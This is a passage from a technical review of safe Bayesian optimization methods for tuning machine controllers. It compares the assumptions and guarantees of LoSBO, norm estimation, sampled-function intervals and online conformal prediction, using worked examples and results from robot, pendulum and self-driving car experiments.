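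In a test with no data, Lederer and colleagues drew the hyperparameters at random 1,000 times, with and without the constraints. The constraints considerably reduced violations of the error bound but could not guarantee that it held. The limits given to the program were tighter than the function's real ones, so the test also suggests that approximate knowledge can help.

Constrained settings may predict the measured data less accurately than the best unconstrained fit. Lederer and colleagues accept this because the constraints are meant to get the uncertainty right where there are no data.

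### Intervals that are no wider than needed

Intervals can also be too wide, and then an agent wastes trials or never starts. *Sharp Calibrated Gaussian Processes* (Capone, Hirche and Pleiss, 2023) describes a method meant to produce intervals that are as narrow as possible while containing the right share of readings. Usually, one set of hyperparameters determines both the posterior mean and the standard deviation. This method takes the mean from a GP fitted in the ordinary way and uses a second set of hyperparameters only to calculate the standard deviation.

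To choose the second set, the program holds back some measurements. Suppose the upper limit should lie above 95 percent of readings. For each candidate set of hyperparameters, the program finds the β at which 95 percent of the held-back readings lie below μ(x) + βσ(x). It then picks the hyperparameters that give the smallest average β²σ²(x) over the held-back points. It does the same separately for the lower limit, so the interval need not be symmetric.

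Changing the lengthscale gives the method more freedom than multiplying σ(x) by a constant. A constant that makes the interval wide enough close to the data may make it far too wide elsewhere. Capone and colleagues compared the two approaches on seven data sets, with 100 repetitions each. The table gives average widths of 95 percent intervals for three of the data sets.

| Data set | Ordinary GP | σ multiplied by a constant | Separate hyperparameters |
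|---|---|---|---|
| Boston house prices | 7.4 | 1.4 | 0.76 |
| Concrete strength | 11 | 2.5 | 0.93 |
| Wine quality | 5.4 | 3.8 | 2.1 |

The second and third methods were about equally well calibrated, so the narrower intervals did not come with extra violations. The ordinary GP was less well calibrated than either.

The ordinary GP was too cautious on Boston house prices in the 2023 paper, although it had missed 41 to 48 percent of readings in the 2022 tests. Part of the difference may arise because the standard deviation in the 2023 paper includes measurement noise, while the one in the 2022 formula does not.

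The 2023 paper also shows that the robust interval can be much wider than the new one. With both methods adjusted to cover practically all readings, the robust interval on house prices was 28.3 wide and missed 0.02 percent of readings, while the new one was 1.2 wide and missed 0.4 percent. On car fuel consumption data, the new interval was 14 times narrower and missed slightly fewer readings.

The guarantee is weak for a safe agent. With m held-back readings, a limit meant to hold with probability p actually holds with a probability within 1/(m + 1) of p. With 19 readings, a 95 percent limit could hold for anywhere from 90 to 100 percent of new readings. This figure is an average over inputs from the same distribution as the held-back ones, so it does not ensure the same coverage at every input. An agent that moves outward from its safe set deliberately chooses inputs unlike the earlier ones.

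Recalibration can also make an agent less cautious. In two tests with ordinary Bayesian optimization, the method typically produced shorter lengthscales than those from the marginal likelihood for one function and longer ones for the other.

### A kernel that is too smooth

With enough well-spread data, fitting the kernel by marginal likelihood can correct a wrong lengthscale. But a squared exponential kernel models functions as smooth at any lengthscale, and real machines produce kinks, for example when a foot touches the ground or a motor reaches its maximum torque.

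The function f(x) = |x| has a kink at 0. If the agent has exact readings at −a and a, both readings equal a, so the GP predicts a value close to a at x = 0, where the true value is 0. The table gives the size of this error in posterior standard deviations for two kernels with lengthscale and signal variance 1. The Matérn kernel is the one used in SafeOpt's quadrotor flights.

| Distance a | Error, squared exponential | Error, Matérn |
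|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.1 | 1.3 |
| 0.25 | 5.8 | 1.5 |
| 0.1 | 14 | 1.9 |
| 0.05 | 28 | 2.6 |

As the readings move closer together, the error shrinks but the standard deviation shrinks faster, so more data improve the predictions while making the stated confidence less reliable. With the squared exponential kernel, β = 2 is too small at every distance in the table, and halving the distance roughly doubles the required β. The Matérn kernel has the same problem in a much milder form, which is a good reason to prefer it for a machine with unknown behavior.

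Fitting the signal variance to the data can limit the damage. For exact readings, the variance with the highest marginal likelihood is

s² = ‖μ‖² / n

where ‖μ‖ is the RKHS norm of the posterior mean under the kernel with signal variance 1. If the function is rougher than the kernel allows, the fitted curve needs larger and larger bumps to pass through closely spaced readings. Its norm keeps growing, and s can grow with it.

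*Maximum likelihood estimation and uncertainty quantification for Gaussian process approximation* (2020) analyzes this effect for noise-free data and Matérn-type kernels. It proves that the intervals of a GP with a fitted signal variance can become too narrow, but only by a factor that grows no faster than √n, where n is the number of data points.

The square root is easy to derive when the function does have a finite norm B. The error at x is then at most Bσ₁(x), where σ₁ is the standard deviation for signal variance 1. The fitted interval has half-width β‖μ‖σ₁(x)/√n. Since ‖μ‖ levels off as data arrive, the ratio of this bound to the half-width grows in proportion to √n. The bound is only an upper limit, and the paper notes that it does not prove that any function's error is that large. For some especially smooth functions, the error shrinks faster than the interval, so the GP becomes too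 cautious.

A result about large n offers little protection when the agent has only a few readings. In the kink example with the Matérn kernel and a = 0.1, two equal readings of 0.1 make the function look nearly constant. The fitted signal standard deviation is then 0.07 instead of 1, and the error at the kink rises from 1.9 to 27 posterior standard deviations. A third reading, at the kink itself, raises the fitted value to 1.1, but by then the agent has already taken the action it needed the interval to judge.

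Other error bounds depend on how densely the measurements cover a region, rather than on a fitted variance. According to Capone and colleagues, researchers have proved such bounds for Matérn kernels with the wrong smoothness parameter. But a safe agent needs the bound outside its safe set, where it cannot take measurements.

### Errors that more data do not cure

On the carbon dioxide data, going from 50 to 300 measurements reduced the ordinary GP's violations from 11 to 1 percent. On house prices, violations rose from 41 to 48 percent with nine times as many measurements, and on the robot arm they stayed at 97 to 98 percent even with 10,000 measurements. These experiments do not show which assumption failed, but they rule out simply waiting until the agent has enough data.

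More data help if the model can represent the true function and the measurements reach the places where the function varies. A wrong prior mean, as on the race car, loses its influence within about a lengthscale of each measurement. A wrong lengthscale can be detected once the measurements span several true lengthscales. But an agent that can measure only within its safe set may never observe the function outside it, and a model whose kernel is too smooth can become more overconfident with every measurement. In both cases, the agent needs information from outside the current run.

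### Learning the prior from earlier machines

The prior can be learned from data on similar tasks. In this setting, meta-learning means fitting the prior to several earlier tasks together and then keeping it for the new one. The simplest version chooses the hyperparameters that maximize the sum of the log marginal likelihoods of the earlier data sets.

Combining small data sets can make the fitted lengthscale more reliable. With one pair of readings 0.6 apart, the fitted lengthscale was at least twice the true value in 42 percent of cases. If ten machines have the same true lengthscale and each contributes one such pair, that share falls to about 2 percent. A new machine then has a reliable lengthscale before its first trial.

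This works only if the tasks are alike in the property the prior describes. If the new machine's true lengthscale is 0.5 and the earlier machines had a lengthscale of 1, then after a first reading of 1.5 the agent certifies actions out to 0.66, when the true lengthscale would allow only 0.33. The earlier data make the engineer more confident in the wrong value, and if the hyperparameters stay fixed, new readings cannot correct it. A varied set of earlier machines would at least show how much the lengthscale differs between them, and the engineer could then choose a value near the short end of that range.

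The prior mean can come from earlier work too. Stenger and colleagues report that Culha and colleagues (2020) used the posterior mean from one robot as the prior mean for a slightly different one, with good results. Pautrat and colleagues (2018) built several prior means from simulations with different parameters and selected the best one automatically. However, only three of the 110 hardware studies in the review reported a prior mean other than zero or a constant.

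## Replacing the norm bound: Lipschitz constants, estimates and sampled functions

Data from earlier machines can help an engineer choose the kernel, but SafeOpt's guarantee also requires B, an upper limit on the function's RKHS norm, and nobody knows how to derive one from engineering knowledge. Three newer designs don't require the engineer to supply B. The first bases safety on a Lipschitz constant, and the second estimates the norm from the agent's own measurements. The third draws random functions from a model the engineer specifies and uses the range they span as the uncertainty interval.

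### Safety from a slope limit

Fiedler and colleagues, who tested SafeOpt with the wrong interval widths, proposed Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimization (LoSBO) in the same paper. The user supplies the Lipschitz constant L and an upper limit E on the size of the measurement error. After a trial at x with reading y, a setting x' joins the safe set if

y − E − L·d(x, x') ≥ h

where d is the distance between the settings and h is the safety threshold. SafeOpt's rule has the same form, with the GP's lower confidence bound in place of y − E.

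The safety proof follows SafeOpt's, except that the lower bound on f(x) comes from the noise limit. The reading is at most E above the true score, so f(x) ≥ y − E, and therefore

f(x') ≥ f(x) − L·d(x, x') ≥ y − E − L·d(x, x') ≥ h

Every setting that joins the safe set is therefore safe, and the starting set is safe by assumption. The guarantee involves no probability, kernel or β.

The GP still determines which safe setting the agent tries next. A wrong lengthscale can waste trials on uninformative settings, but it cannot add an unsafe setting to the safe set. Engineers can therefore adjust β freely and refit the hyperparameters during a run, which Berkenkamp and colleagues avoided on the quadrotor for safety reasons.

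In the example with a threshold of 0, let L = 2 and E = 0.3. The reading of 1.5 at x = 0 certifies everything from −0.6 to 0.6, and a reading of 1.4 at x = 0.6 moves the right edge to 1.15. These limits are close to those from the GP with β = 2. If the second reading is −3 instead, it certifies nothing and the left edge stays at −0.6, whereas the GP moved that edge out to −1.73. The two readings also prove that L or E is wrong, because they differ by 4.5 and the assumptions allow a difference of at most 2 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.3 = 1.8. LoSBO does not check for this, and a check could detect the error only after the unsafe trial.

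Gaussian noise has no upper limit, so any finite E can fail. With a noise standard deviation of 0.1 and E = 0.3, the chance that at least one of 20 readings is more than 0.3 too high is 2.7 percent. If the noise has a known limit, Fiedler and colleagues suggest setting E to twice that limit when false alarms are costly. With a smaller E, the agent may run a barely safe setting and get a reading below the threshold, which looks like a violation and might trigger an emergency stop.

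### Who could know the Lipschitz constant

The original SafeOpt theorem already assumed a known Lipschitz constant L, bounded noise and a safe starting set, so LoSBO drops assumptions without adding any. But many SafeOpt implementations, including the one on the quadrotor, no longer used L.

Unlike the RKHS norm, the Lipschitz constant L has a meaning that engineers can discuss, and Fiedler and colleagues suggest deriving it from physical knowledge or detailed simulations. Estimating L from trials on the machine doesn't solve the problem, because those trials must already be safe. Stenger and colleagues caution that finding an upper bound on L is not trivial in practice.

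A single Lipschitz constant L for the whole search region may permit only tiny steps in the safe region, because the function may be much steeper in the unsafe region. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* gives the example of a system whose state is multiplied by a at every step. After 100,000 steps, the state has shrunk by a factor of about 22,000 if a = 0.9999 and grown by about the same factor if a = 1.0001. Changing a controller parameter so that a crosses 1 therefore greatly changes the final state, and L has to be large enough to allow for this.

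The protection fails if L is too small. If the true constant in the example is 4 instead of 2, the score at x = 0.6 could be as low as 1.5 − 0.3 − 4 × 0.6 = −1.2, even though LoSBO has certified that setting as safe.

### LoSBO against SafeOpt with valid intervals

Fiedler and colleagues ran LoSBO on the same 100 random functions as SafeOpt, again 10,000 times each. LoSBO explored with β = 2 and had no unsafe trials. Only 0.018 percent of its runs never started exploring, compared with 30 percent for SafeOpt with a valid β and the correct norm. LoSBO's average final score was 90.9 percent, against 82.5 percent for SafeOpt with a valid β and 88.8 percent for SafeOpt with β = 2. The GP's overconfidence apparently helped LoSBO explore, and it did no harm because the GP had no influence on the safe set.

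The conditions suited LoSBO. It was given an L only 10 percent above the steepest slope on a fine grid, and the measurement error was at most 0.01. Low noise particularly helps LoSBO because the method certifies settings from single readings.

The paper also tested GPs with the wrong lengthscale or kernel. With a lengthscale four times too long, SafeOpt became unsafe even with its valid formula for β. The paper reports violations in 12.57 percent of all runs but in only 943 of 10,000 runs (9.43 percent) for the worst function. An average cannot exceed the worst case, so at least one of these figures is wrong. A lengthscale five times too short reduced both methods' performance more than one that was too long. Using a squared exponential kernel for functions from a Matérn kernel with the same lengthscale made almost no difference.

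LoSBO has no proof that it eventually finds the best reachable setting. SafeOpt's proof depends on the safe set growing as the GP's intervals shrink, and in LoSBO the intervals do not affect the safe set. Suppose E is 0.3 and the score at the edge of the safe set is 0.2 above the threshold. SafeOpt can measure there repeatedly until its lower bound is close to 0.2 above the threshold, which lets it certify settings further out. LoSBO can certify them only if a single reading is more than 0.1 too high. Fiedler and colleagues suspect that LoSBO fails to explore properly on some functions, but they did not encounter one in their experiments.

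Like SafeOpt, LoSBO searches a grid, which becomes impractical with more than about three parameters. The same paper therefore presents a version that needs no grid. LoSBO's safe set consists of the starting set and a ball around each measured setting with enough margin, so a standard optimizer can search each ball for the highest upper confidence bound.

### A steering controller on a test track

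In *Lipschitz Safe Bayesian Optimization for Automotive Control*, Menn, Pelizzari and colleagues (2025) extended LoSBO to handle several safety requirements and tuned the steering controller of a self-driving Opel Astra. The car drove laps of a test track at about 55 km/h on the straights and had to stay within 2 meters of its planned line. On one straight, the program also simulated a 1-meter deviation from the line. The car had to correct its course without turning faster than 0.2 radians per second, since faster turning is a sign of oscillation.

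The car did not stop between laps, so the program had to choose the next setting before the current lap's result arrived. A GP's σ(x) does not depend on the measured values, so the program could add the current setting to the GP with the predicted value as a placeholder. The program used only completed laps to enlarge the safe set.

| Run on the car | Parameters | Laps tested | Violations | Improvement over the run's starting controller |
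|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 15 | 0 | 70% |
| Second | 3 | 13 | 0 | about 28% |

Menn and colleagues estimated the Lipschitz constants from a grid of simulated settings and their knowledge of the controller. With each parameter's range scaled to 1, they used L = 3 for the turning rate in simulation but 1.5 on the car. They say the values for the car came from expert knowledge and the simulations, but they don't explain why the turning rate should change only half as fast on the real vehicle. The smaller constant makes the search less cautious, so the safety argument on the car depends on this judgment.

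The larger constant would have been very restrictive. In the simulations, E for the turning rate was 0.1, so even a lap on which the car did not turn at all after the disturbance would have certified only settings within (0.2 − 0.1)/3 = 0.033 of the one tested.

During the car trials, the optimizer received some false readings because of communication errors. Menn and colleagues count the lack of violations as a sign of robustness, but the proof does not cover readings that are wrong by more than E. A reading that was far too high could have led the optimizer to certify an unsafe controller.

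In simulation, neither this method nor SafeOpt-MC violated a requirement in 100 runs of each setup. The study therefore shows that engineers can choose workable Lipschitz constants for a real vehicle, but not that LoSBO is safer than SafeOpt in this task.

### Estimating the norm during the run

Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2024), in *PACSBO*, keep SafeOpt's intervals but estimate B from the measurements. The agent can calculate the norm of its posterior mean, which approaches the true norm from below as data accumulate. For noise-free readings, the reason is that the true function equals the posterior mean μ plus a remainder r that is zero at every measured input, and their norms satisfy

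‖f‖² = ‖μ‖² + ‖r‖²

The agent knows the first term, but the data alone put no limit on the second.

PACSBO first predicts the norm with a neural network. The researchers trained it on SafeOpt runs with artificial functions of known norm, using the norm of the posterior mean and a measure of how densely the agent had sampled. The program then generates q random functions that fit the readings. Each is a sum of N kernel-shaped bumps. Some of the weights make the function fit the data, and the others are random numbers between −a and a, for bumps at random positions. The prediction B passes the check if

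B ≥ (average norm of the random functions) + M √( ln(2/δ) / (2q) )

where M is the difference between the largest and smallest norms that such functions can have. The square-root term allows for error in an average over finitely many functions. If B fails the check, the program draws more functions, up to a limit, and after that multiplies B by a safety factor.

The theorem assumes that the true norm is no larger than the expected norm of the random functions. Under that assumption, a B that passes is at least the true norm with probability 1 − δ, where the probability is only over the program's own draws.

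That expected norm depends heavily on N and a, which the user chooses. The random weights have variance a²/3, so before any data the root-mean-square norm is a√(N/3), or 5.8 for N = 100 and a = 1. The paper's example uses these settings with a true norm of 1. The required B was 5.71 after 5 readings, 2.96 after 20, and 1.71 after 50. With 5 readings, B still mostly reflected the choice of N and a, and it came close to the true norm only with dense sampling.

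Tokmak and colleagues compared PACSBO with SafeOpt on a function of norm 2. With a = 1, PACSBO explored faster than SafeOpt with B = 10. With a = 0.04, PACSBO stayed safe, while SafeOpt with B = 0.4 ran unsafe trials. But at a = 0.04, the random functions have a root-mean-square norm of only 0.23 before any data, so they gave little protection. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that when a is too small, the formal bound means little and a good result depends on the neural network.

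PACSBO also tuned the controller of a Furuta pendulum, an inverted pendulum mounted on a rotating arm, with no failures in 15 trials.

### A tighter estimate and a stronger assumption

The 2025 follow-up, *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, replaces the average with a ranking. The program draws 1,000 random functions that fit the data and discards those with the largest norms (about 78 with the paper's settings). It then sets B to the largest remaining norm or the neural network's prediction, whichever is higher.

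The guarantee assumes that the true norm and the 1,000 random norms are independent draws from the same distribution. B is then high enough with probability at least 90 percent, unless the 1,000 draws were unrepresentative, which has a probability of at most 1 percent. With a 1 percent allowance for noise, the probability that a whole run is safe is about 89 percent. SafeOpt with a known norm and the same noise allowance would guarantee 99 percent.

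Even the 89 percent is questionable, because the paper applies the probability for one trial to all trials together. The proof keeps the smaller of the new and previous estimates after each trial, so one estimate that is too low makes all later ones too low. The chance of such an error could therefore grow over a run.

The paper acknowledges that generating the random functions imposes a prior on f and that the method is essentially Bayesian. But it argues that choosing B in advance also restricts the possible functions, and that an estimate at least responds to data.

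In a test on 200 functions with norms between 1 and 10, the method underestimated only two norms. However, its random functions had 500 bumps and a = 1, so their root-mean-square norm was 12.9 before any data were used, which is larger than any of the true norms. The test therefore shows little about what happens when the user's choices are too optimistic.

The same caution applies to the comparison with SafeOpt on a function of norm 5. SafeOpt was too slow with B = 25 and unsafe with B = 1, while the new method stayed safe and found the best setting. But both values of B were wrong by a factor of five, whereas the new method's random functions were on a suitable scale for this function.

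The new method also estimates separate norms for small regions around the measured settings. A function can be smooth near the safe settings and very rough elsewhere, so a local norm allows wider exploration than a single norm for the whole search region. Smaller regions also allow finer grids, which helps when there are many parameters. In six simulated control tasks with up to eight parameters, the method improved controllers trained under slightly different conditions without breaking the safety limits. SafeOpt often broke the limits when B was small, and mostly explored little or stopped early when B was large. The new method also ran 30 trials on a real Furuta pendulum without a violation.

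*Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* (2026) tests an error bound, based on an estimated norm, for a curve through 50 data points, which is more than either pendulum experiment collected.

### An interval made of sampled functions

*Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) replaced SafeOpt's assumptions about the noise with samples from a noise model, but it still required a known norm. *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (Tokmak, Karvonen and colleagues, 2026) samples the unknown function as well as the noise, and its method no longer uses the norm.

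The engineer writes the function as a weighted sum of building blocks, such as kernel-shaped bumps, waves or steps, and specifies a probability distribution for the weights. To draw one function, the program samples the weights and an error for each reading. It then changes the weights as little as possible so that the function passes through the readings minus those errors. After many draws, the lowest and highest values at each setting form the interval. A setting is safe if the lowest value is at or above the threshold.

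The guarantee comes from the scenario approach, a method for making decisions from random samples. If the true function comes from the same distribution as the sampled functions, it is no more likely than any of them to form part of the interval's edges. In the paper's example, 28 of the 674 sampled functions formed the edges, so the true function would leave the interval with a probability of roughly 28/675, or 4 percent. The formal guarantee is that this probability is at most 10 percent, with 99.9 percent confidence that the sample was not misleading.

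An older version of the theorem depends on the number of grid points rather than the number of functions that form the edges. For the same example, with 1,000 grid points, it requires 21,338 functions. The extra functions make the interval wider over most of the range.

Tokmak and colleagues tested the method on a Furuta pendulum by tuning two of the controller's four gains. The arm had to stay within 90 degrees of its central position and the pendulum within 45 degrees of upright. None of the 20 trials violated these limits, and the pendulum swung much less with the best controller than with the initial one.

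The building blocks were Matérn kernels with a lengthscale of 0.01, with each gain scaled from 0 to 1. As on the quadrotor, each trial therefore gave information only about nearby settings. The short lengthscale was a cautious choice and may partly explain the safe record.

The guarantee also applies to each trial separately. If each of 20 trials had a 10 percent chance of a missed interval and the misses were independent, the chance of at least one miss would be 88 percent. In practice the misses are closely related, and many would not lead to an unsafe trial, but the theorem does not bound the risk over the whole run.

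### Jumps and a wrong sampling model

Sampling functions makes it easy to allow for jumps, which can occur when a small change in a setting makes a robot lose its footing. A function with a jump has no finite Lipschitz constant, so LoSBO cannot handle it. The RKHS of a squared exponential or Matérn kernel contains only continuous functions. Tokmak and colleagues built functions from step-shaped Haar wavelets, drawing the weights from a distribution that occasionally produces large values. In a test on an artificial function, the interval contained the true function after one reading and after fifteen. The pendulum experiment used continuous building blocks instead.

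The sampling model must correctly describe where jumps can occur and how large they can be. If the engineer draws only smooth functions and the machine has a jump, 21,338 samples will miss it just as 674 will. More samples reduce random sampling error, but they cannot correct the distribution they are drawn from.

The program's way of fitting functions to the readings adds another assumption. The theorem requires that, after each set of readings, the true function has the same distribution as the sampled ones. The paper notes that the fitting does not generally produce draws from the Bayesian posterior, and it leaves the effect of a wrong model to future work.

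### One reading under different assumptions

We can check whether a design has removed the prior assumption by keeping the data fixed and changing what the user supplies. Suppose again that the only reading is 1.5 at x = 0 and the threshold is 0.

| Design | User's choice | Certified distance |
|---|---|---|
| LoSBO, E = 0.3 | L = 2 | 0.60 |
| LoSBO, E = 0.3 | L = 1 | 1.20 |
| Norm from random functions, N = 100 | a = 1 | 0.12 |
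| Norm from random functions, N = 100 | a = 0.2 | 0.24 |
| Interval from 674 sampled functions | lengthscale 1 | about 0.45 |
| Interval from 674 sampled functions | lengthscale 2 | about 0.9 |

In the middle rows, B is the typical norm of a random function that passes through the reading, and β comes from the determinant formula with δ = 0.01. In the last two rows, the functions come from a GP with a squared exponential kernel. In each design, the second choice doubles the certified distance without any new data, so a prior assumption still determines how far the agent may go.

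LoSBO comes closest to removing an assumption, because its safety no longer depends on the norm bound or the kernel. It still assumes a bound on the function's slope, which an engineer can compare with a simulation and can disprove with two measurements.

Norm estimation mostly replaces the assumption about the norm bound B with assumptions about a and N, and an engineer who cannot choose B has no better basis for choosing those. The influence of a and N fades as measurements accumulate, but only where the agent samples densely, and the agent has hardly any data at the start of a run.

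Sampling functions requires the largest assumption of the three, a full probability distribution instead of a single number, but an engineer can plot a few dozen of the sampled functions and judge whether the machine could plausibly behave that way. This is easier than judging an RKHS norm. Even if the distribution is reasonable, the guarantee is an average over all the machines the distribution describes, whereas LoSBO's guarantee applies to the particular machine being tuned if L and E are large enough for it.

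## Widening the interval after violations: online conformal prediction

LoSBO, norm estimation and sampled functions all need an assumption about the unknown function before the first trial. Conformal prediction instead corrects a model's intervals according to how often the model has been wrong, and it works even if the model is bad. *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (Zhang, Park and Simeone, 2023) builds a version of SafeOpt on this idea. This version limits the fraction of unsafe trials in a run whatever the true function is, but the limit cannot be zero.

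### Letting past errors set β

Suppose an engineer has fitted a GP and held out 19 readings. The engineer computes the error of each prediction in posterior standard deviations, |y − μ(x)| / σ(x), and sets β to the largest of the 19 values. If the next reading comes from the same source, its error is equally likely to have any of the 20 ranks. It is the largest with probability 1/20, so the interval μ(x) ± βσ(x) contains the reading with probability 95 percent.

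This argument holds for any kernel. If a GP's lengthscale is too long, its errors are larger relative to σ(x), so β is larger and the interval wider. Gibbs and Candès (2021) explain in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* that the method works with any prediction model, as long as the data are exchangeable. Data are exchangeable if every ordering of the readings is equally probable, as when someone draws all the inputs at random from one distribution. However, 95 percent coverage requires at least 19 such readings and 99 percent requires 99, and an agent at the start of a run has almost none.

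Pion and Vazquez (2025), in *Design-marginal calibration of Gaussian process predictive distributions*, recalibrated GPs without setting data aside. They removed each measurement in turn, predicted it from the others, and recorded the error in standard deviations. Their conformal method ranks these errors. Their Bayesian method keeps the GP's mean and fits a bell-shaped curve with adjustable tails to the errors, choosing one of the wider curves that the errors support. The table gives the share of 4,000 random test inputs at which a 95 percent interval contained the true value, averaged over 100 repetitions.

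| Test function (inputs) | Ordinary GP | Conformal | Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldstein–Price (2) | 88% | 93% | 93% |
| Rosenbrock (6) | 91% | 93% | 94% |
| Dixon–Price (4) | 92% | 93% | 94% |
| Hartmann (3) | 95% | 94% | 96% |
| Branin (2) | 100% | 95% | 97% |

The conformal method fell slightly short of 95 percent on most functions. Its guarantee requires hyperparameters chosen independently of the calibration data, but Pion and Vazquez used the same measurements for both. The Bayesian method has no such guarantee, but its smooth predictions are easier to use in an optimizer.

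### Inputs that an agent chooses

These percentages are averages over random inputs, and a safe agent does not choose its inputs at random. An extreme example, adapted from one by Pion and Vazquez, shows how much this matters. Let the true score be −0.5 at every setting from 0 to 1, so that every setting is unsafe under a threshold of 0. A bad model has σ(x) = 1 everywhere and a mean that rises from far too low near x = 0 to far too high near x = 1, following the quantiles of a Gaussian:

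μ(x) = −0.5 + Φ⁻¹(x)

With β = 1.96, the interval contains the true score at exactly 95 percent of the settings. The lower bound is above 0 only for x greater than 0.993, where the interval misses the true score. The agent therefore certifies only these settings, and all of them are unsafe. The agent certifies settings with high lower bounds, and a lower bound can be high because the setting is good or because the model is wrong there.

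*Conformal Prediction Under Feedback Covariate Shift for Biomolecular Design* (2022) calls the general problem feedback covariate shift, in which new inputs depend on earlier data while the relationship between inputs and outputs stays the same. In *Bayesian Optimization with Conformal Prediction Sets*, Stanton, Maddox and Wilson (2022) steered an optimizer toward regions where reweighted conformal intervals should hold. This often improved coverage at the chosen inputs, but they acknowledge that the guarantee does not apply to data an optimizer collected.

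*Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (Prinster, Stanton and colleagues, 2024) proves that conformal prediction can in principle handle any data distribution, including data that an agent gathers through its own choices. The most general version takes far too much computation, so the paper derives practical algorithms for particular cases. These algorithms cover only a fixed rule for choosing actions. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) explains that using the resulting intervals to select the rule creates a new dependence on the data, which invalidates the guarantee.

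### A feedback rule

Online conformal prediction avoids the need for exchangeable data by correcting the interval after every prediction. In the version by Gibbs and Candès, α is the share of misses the user accepts and αₜ is the error rate the program aims for at step t. If errₜ is 1 when the interval misses and 0 when it does not, the update is

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + η(α − errₜ)

where η is the step size. A miss lowers αₜ, which widens the next interval, and a hit raises it slightly. If αₜ falls below zero, the program returns an infinitely wide interval, which cannot miss, so αₜ has to rise again. Since αₜ stays within fixed limits, the misses and hits must balance in the long run. After T steps, the observed miss rate differs from α by at most

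(max{α₁, 1 − α₁} + η) / (Tη)

This holds for any sequence of data, even one chosen to defeat the method. Gibbs and Candès tested the rule on stock-market volatility with a target of 90 percent coverage. Its coverage stayed near the target through the 2008 financial crisis, when a version without feedback failed on the shares of the mortgage company Fannie Mae.

With their settings, η = 0.005 and α = α₁ = 0.1, the gap between the miss rate and its target after T steps is at most 181/T. This bound is uninformative for the first 181 steps, and it guarantees a miss rate within one percentage point of the target only after about 18,000 steps. A robot limited to 20 trials needs a larger step size and a different way to count errors.

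### From violations to β

Zhang and colleagues count unsafe trials instead of missed intervals. Their method, Safe-BOCP, keeps a caution level cₜ and updates it after each trial:

cₜ₊₁ = cₜ + η(errₜ − a)

Here errₜ is 1 if the trial violated the safety constraint and 0 otherwise. An unsafe trial raises the caution level by η(1 − a), and a safe one lowers it by ηa. The program then converts the caution level to β:

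βₜ = Φ⁻¹( (cₜ + 1) / 2 )

β is set so that a Gaussian variable falls within β standard deviations of its mean with probability cₜ. For example, cₜ = 0.95 gives β = 1.96. If cₜ is 0 or less, β is 0. If cₜ is 1 or more, β is infinite and the safe set shrinks to the starting set, which is assumed to be safe. Otherwise, the agent rebuilds the safe set from the GP's lower bounds and picks its next trial as SafeOpt does.

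The user chooses the number of trials T and the permitted fraction α of unsafe ones. The program sets a from them:

a = (αT − 1 − (1 − c₁)/η) / (T − 1)

For example, with T = 20, α = 0.2, η = 0.5 and c₁ = 0.95, a is 0.153, so a safe trial lowers the caution level by 0.076 and an unsafe one raises it by 0.424. In the run below, the fourth trial is unsafe. The last column isolates the effect of β by giving the distance the agent would certify from the single reading of 1.5 at x = 0 in the earlier example.

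| Trial | Caution level c | β | Certified distance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 1.96 | 0.67 | safe |
| 2 | 0.87 | 1.53 | 0.81 | safe |
| 3 | 0.80 | 1.27 | 0.92 | safe |
| 4 | 0.72 | 1.08 | 1.03 | unsafe |
| 5 | 1.14 | infinite | starting setting only | safe |
| 6 | 1.07 | infinite | starting setting only | safe |
| 7 | 0.99 | 2.66 | 0.51 | safe |
| 8 | 0.92 | 1.73 | 0.74 | safe |

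The violation makes the agent return to its starting setting for two trials. It then resumes with a wider interval than it had at the beginning, and β starts to fall again.

### The guarantee

For noise-free measurements, Zhang and colleagues proved that at most a fraction α of the T trials are unsafe. The result involves no probability and no assumption about the function, the kernel or the norm. Adding up the updates over a run with V unsafe trials gives

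c_{T+1} = c₁ + η(V − aT)

The caution level can rise only from a value below 1, because at 1 or above the agent stays in the starting set and cannot cause a violation. It therefore always stays below 1 + η(1 − a). Substituting this limit gives

V < a(T − 1) + 1 + (1 − c₁)/η = αT

In the example, αT is 4, so at most three trials can be unsafe.

The proof requires a starting set that is safe, a correct record of every violation, and a positive a. The theorem is stated for any α above zero, but a is positive only if αT is greater than 1 + (1 − c₁)/η. No settings can guarantee zero violations, because the first trial uses a finite β and may be unsafe. In a run of 20 trials, one unsafe trial is 5 percent, so a limit of 1 percent cannot be guaranteed.

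The guarantee is also weak evidence that the GP's uncertainty estimates are good. An agent would satisfy the same limit if it tried settings at random until it had used up its allowed violations, then returned permanently to the starting set. The GP affects how much the agent learns from those violations.

### Noisy measurements

With noise, a reading above zero may come from an unsafe setting. The noisy version therefore counts a trial as a violation whenever the reading is below a margin ω. The program chooses the smallest ω for which

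P(noise ≥ ω) ≤ 1 − (1 − δ)^(1/T)

With probability at least 1 − δ, every unsafe trial is then counted, and the fraction of unsafe trials is at most α. For Gaussian noise, 25 trials and δ = 0.1, the margin is 2.6 times the noise standard deviation.

One step of the published proof is wrong, because a reading at a safe starting setting can fall below ω even when β is infinite. The number of counted violations can therefore exceed αT. The limit on truly unsafe trials still holds, because these false alarms only make the agent more cautious, and a truly unsafe trial can happen only while the caution level is below 1.

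This version assumes a known limit on how often large errors occur. Zhang and colleagues also offer a way to estimate that limit from samples of the noise, but the probability being estimated is very small, so many samples are needed. For 25 trials and δ = 0.1, 95 percent confidence in the estimate would take at least 85,000 samples.

### Against SafeOpt with right and wrong assumptions

The main test used a constraint function of one variable with a known norm. Zhang and colleagues ran each method 1,000 times with noise-free safety readings, once with the correct kernel and once with a lengthscale three times too long. The score is the value of the recommended setting as a percentage of the best safe value. These are the results for 20 trials and α = 0.1:

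| GP kernel | SafeOpt, unsafe trials | SafeOpt, score | Safe-BOCP, unsafe trials | Safe-BOCP, score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, B at least the true norm | none | about 83% | under 10% | 84.5% |
| Lengthscale three times too long | over 10% | above 87.5% | under 10% | about 87.5% |

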